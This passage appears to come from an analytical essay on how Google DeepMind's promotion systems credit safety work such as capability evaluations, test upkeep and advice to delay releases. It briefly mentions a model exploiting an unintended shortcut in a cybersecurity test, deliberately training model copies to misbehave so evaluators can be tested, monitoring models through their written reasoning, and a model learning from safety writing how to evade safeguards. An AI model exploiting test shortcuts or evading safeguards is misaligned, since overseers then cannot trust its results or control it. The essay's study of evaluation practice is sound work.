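An evaluator spends two months testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and concludes that it couldn't. The company can put this result in its safety report and go ahead with the release, but a careless evaluator would probably have reported the same result.

Suppose 5 per cent of new models are dangerous. A careful test detects 90 per cent of them, a careless test detects 30 per cent, and neither gives false alarms.

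| | Careful test | Careless test |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Passed models that are dangerous | 0.5% | 3.6% |

A model that passes the careless test is almost seven times as likely to be dangerous as one that passes the careful test. But both evaluators will pass nearly every model, so a committee that looks only at results will have trouble telling which evaluator was careful.

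Someone who knows the details of an evaluation can judge it better. In one of the cybersecurity tests on Gemini 3 Pro, the model found a shortcut its testers hadn't intended, and they had to decide whether it could also have completed the harder task they had meant to set. Specialists thought it probably could, so DeepMind counted the attempt as a success, which contributed to a published score of 11 out of 12. Shah doubts that outsiders can learn much from such a score. A committee of strangers under Perf would have had the same difficulty unless the evaluator explained such decisions in the packet and a specialist confirmed them.

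Under GRAD, the manager probably knows which evaluators are careful. But a reassuring result helps the manager release on schedule whether or not the test was good. Shah says that requiring tests before a launch gives people at a company a strong incentive to make the tests quick. A manager under pressure might therefore give more credit to an evaluator who takes two weeks than to one who takes two months and finds the same thing.

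Shah would prefer to rely partly on tests of earlier models, with thresholds low enough to give warning well before a model becomes dangerous. This would give evaluators more time, because they wouldn't have to finish every test between the end of training and the launch. The approach depends on abilities improving gradually, as he expects them to. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes in training can alter it. He also says DeepMind checks for present-day harms, such as incitement to violence, before every launch.

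### A year of keeping tests valid

A set of safety tests needs constant upkeep. Some tasks break when the surrounding software changes. Others become too easy as models improve, or turn out to have shortcuts. Suppose an engineer spends a year repairing these tasks, writing harder ones, and running them on older models so that colleagues can compare results.

This work can make the figures look worse, as Lynch's repairs did. For example, a set of 40 hacking tasks might include six that are too broken for any model to complete. A model that completes 17 of the 40 scores 43 per cent. If an engineer repairs the six and the same model then completes four of them as well, it scores 53 per cent and looks more dangerous, although it hasn't changed. If the engineer instead removes a shortcut, the score may fall, and outsiders may suspect that Google changed the test to make the model look safer.

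Critics complained that DeepMind's standard for a worrying result seemed to rise with each model's abilities. Shah replied that between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, his colleagues had improved their tests for weapons risks and their understanding of how someone might misuse a model. He acknowledged that outsiders can't easily tell such improvements from a change in the standard. He also said DeepMind had left detailed results of one cybersecurity test out of its Gemini 3 Pro report because it expected to revise the test and would then have had to explain why the old and new results weren't comparable.

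Under Perf, the engineer could have listed the repairs but would have struggled to show what they achieved. Colleagues who ran the tests could have vouched for the repairs, but a committee might still have considered the work routine. Under GRAD, a manager who understands testing could make a good case for the work. Shah's preference for people who get obvious things done suggests that DeepMind has such managers.

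Maintenance is also more likely to earn credit when it makes testing faster. An engineer who cuts a test from ten days to three helps the manager meet the next launch date. Adding harder tasks that lengthen the test to twelve days may improve safety more, but it makes that date harder to meet.

### Advice that delays a release

In the last case, a researcher finds signs of a serious fault and advises DeepMind to delay a model by two weeks, but can't require it to. Shah described his team's role as advisory and said that if Sundar Pichai disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah would take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who could then recommend against the launch.

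Good advice to delay a launch will often look like a mistake afterwards. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has the fault, and that Google would lose 30 units if the fault reached users. A delay would lose Google 2 units and would certainly reveal the fault if it exists. The delay avoids an average loss of 6 units, so the researcher is right to recommend it. But the extra tests will find nothing in four out of five such cases, and the people whose launch was late will remember the delay.

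The researcher's evidence is a memo and some test results, which may be too confidential to share widely. Under Perf, as with ethics work, some of the colleagues giving feedback might have been people whose launch the researcher had delayed. If the executives rejected the advice and nothing went wrong, the committee would have had almost no reason to credit the researcher for it.

GRAD could produce a much better or much worse result, depending on the manager. Dragan began as DeepMind's head of safety, but when Shah spoke she was also helping to lead Gemini's post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Someone in that position can get a warning heard and knows enough to judge whether it was reasonable, but a delay would also affect her own project.

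Shah sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need, and he rejects the idea that safety staff and the company are adversaries. Nanda similarly thinks a researcher gains influence by becoming a trusted adviser who is as willing to dismiss an exaggerated danger as to report a real one. On this view, a single delay matters less than a reputation for good judgement. But building that reputation can take years, and a new manager may not know about it.

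### The five cases compared

The table sets out the results. The ratings are analysis based on the reasoning above, not on records of actual promotions.

| Work | Evidence | Who can vouch for it | Can its effect be shown? | Manager's goals | Case under Perf | Case under GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a new method | Paper and experiments | Co-authors and outside researchers | In experiments, but perhaps not in Gemini | Little effect | Strong | Strong if the manager values papers |
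| Safeguard in Gemini | Launch record and before-and-after tests | Product and safety teams | Yes | Helps | Strong, unless it looks too simple | Strong |
| Test that finds no danger | Safety report | Specialists who know the test | Only that the model passed | Helps if it is quick | Moderate | Moderate, or strong if the manager rewards care |
| Upkeep of tests | Record of repairs | Colleagues who use the tests | Partly, though scores may look worse | Helps later launches but may slow the next one | Weak | Depends on the manager |
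| Advice that delays a release | Memo and test results | Whoever received the advice | Only if the delay reveals a fault | Conflicts with the schedule | Weak | Depends heavily on the manager |

GRAD makes maintenance and advisory work more likely to support a promotion case, because someone who knows the work can explain it. But this work is also the most likely to set back the manager's schedule.

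### Research ladders and sympathetic managers

A critic could say this analysis treats safety researchers too much like Lynch. These researchers publish, Google has judged research scientists by research standards, and many of their managers chose the field because they worry about dangerous AI. Such managers already believe prevention is important, whether or not a committee says so.

Two careers suggest that safety work doesn't keep people from advancing at DeepMind, though neither shows what happened in a promotion round. Dragan went from leading safety to helping lead a central part of Gemini's development. Nanda joined expecting to work as an individual researcher but took over his team within months, when its leader stepped down. He was 26 and had no doctorate when he gave his interviews.

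Many safety researchers also have motives other than promotion. Nanda had an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm, but decided to try AI safety instead. A lab whose researchers care about the result can probably rely on unrewarded work more than most employers can. Such researchers might spend a year repairing tests even if it didn't help them get promoted.

A research ladder protects researchers who write papers much more than engineers who keep the tests working. Shah said that his team's needs were shifting towards software engineering. If he hires accordingly, a growing share of the team will do work that produces few papers. The limits on publication could also weaken this protection for researchers who study flaws in Google's own products.

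A sympathetic manager can also disagree with a researcher about what makes AI safer. Shah is skeptical that detailed safety reports hold companies to account. He said that anyone who wanted a more detailed report could join his team and put in the time. He would evidently allow the work, but he doesn't consider it the most important.

The objection is therefore most convincing for researchers who publish and engineers whose safeguards reach users, and less convincing for staff who maintain systems or give unwelcome advice. Those staff depend on one manager's judgement and perhaps on their own willingness to work without credit.

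### Evidence that could credit prevention

Google could start by not counting effort toward promotion. Shah objects to outsiders who judge a company by how much it spends on safety, and imagines a company that boasts of 1,000 hours of testing when its staff ignored the results. A promotion committee that counted hours or tests would encourage the same behaviour.

Goals that the manager and employee agree on beforehand would be more useful, especially for maintenance. They might agree in January that the engineer will repair every broken task within 30 days and rerun three older models after each major change. In December, the committee could check whether this happened without guessing how many disasters it prevented. Goals can also protect a study that produces nothing usable. For 2025, Shah set his team six concrete aims and guessed that it would achieve four or five. One was to study how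 well researchers can monitor a model through its written reasoning. He was willing to call the study a success if it produced good evidence, even if nobody could use the results, unless the team should have foreseen that problem.

An engineer could game the repair goal by reporting fewer broken tasks or deleting the ones that are hardest to fix, so someone else should check a random sample of the tasks, including deleted ones. A goal can also become harmful during the year. Shah recalls that researchers once wanted to add more writing about AI safety to models' training data so that the models could help with safety research. Many now prefer to remove it, partly because a model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. An engineer with a target for adding such texts might have kept adding them after colleagues changed their minds. The manager and employee should be able to revise a goal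 if they record why, though a weak performer could use this to drop a goal they were about to miss.

Review by outside specialists would help most with tests that find no danger. Shah favours giving independent evaluators enough access to examine a company's practices in detail. The same people could assess an individual evaluator's work, such as how the evaluator handled shortcuts and whether the tasks resembled what a real attacker would do. Their opinion would let a committee tell the careful tests from the careless ones in the earlier example.

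But the field is small, and reviewers may be friends of the researcher or hope for a job at DeepMind. Two specialists could also agree to praise each other's work. Google could reduce these risks by choosing reviewers at random from a large group. But the details of weapons tests are dangerous to share, and Shah thinks many outside evaluators have weaker information security than Google. For these tests, the group might have to be so small that everyone knows everyone else.

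Google could also plant faults for evaluators to find. Colleagues could secretly train a copy of a model to misbehave in ten ways. On average, a test that detects 90 per cent of faults would find nine, and one that detects 30 per cent would find three. This could reveal in a month a difference that might take years to appear in real releases. Evaluators might learn what planted faults usually look like and neglect everything else, so different people would have to design the faults each time. Someone could also leak the answers, or the designers could make the faults too easy to find because they wanted their colleagues to do well.

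Someone who advises on releases could write down the chance of a serious fault in each one before anyone knows the outcome. Committees could then judge the forecasts as a group instead of blaming the adviser for each delay that found no serious fault. If an adviser gives a 20 per cent chance for each of 20 releases, and the company tests them all thoroughly, about four should have faults. But even if every forecast is right, the number could easily be anything from one to seven by chance, so one person's record would take years to become informative.

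An adviser who knows that a fifth of all releases have a serious fault could also write "20 per cent" every time and appear perfectly accurate without examining any model. To catch this, the committee would have to check whether the adviser gave higher probabilities to the releases that turned out to be faulty.
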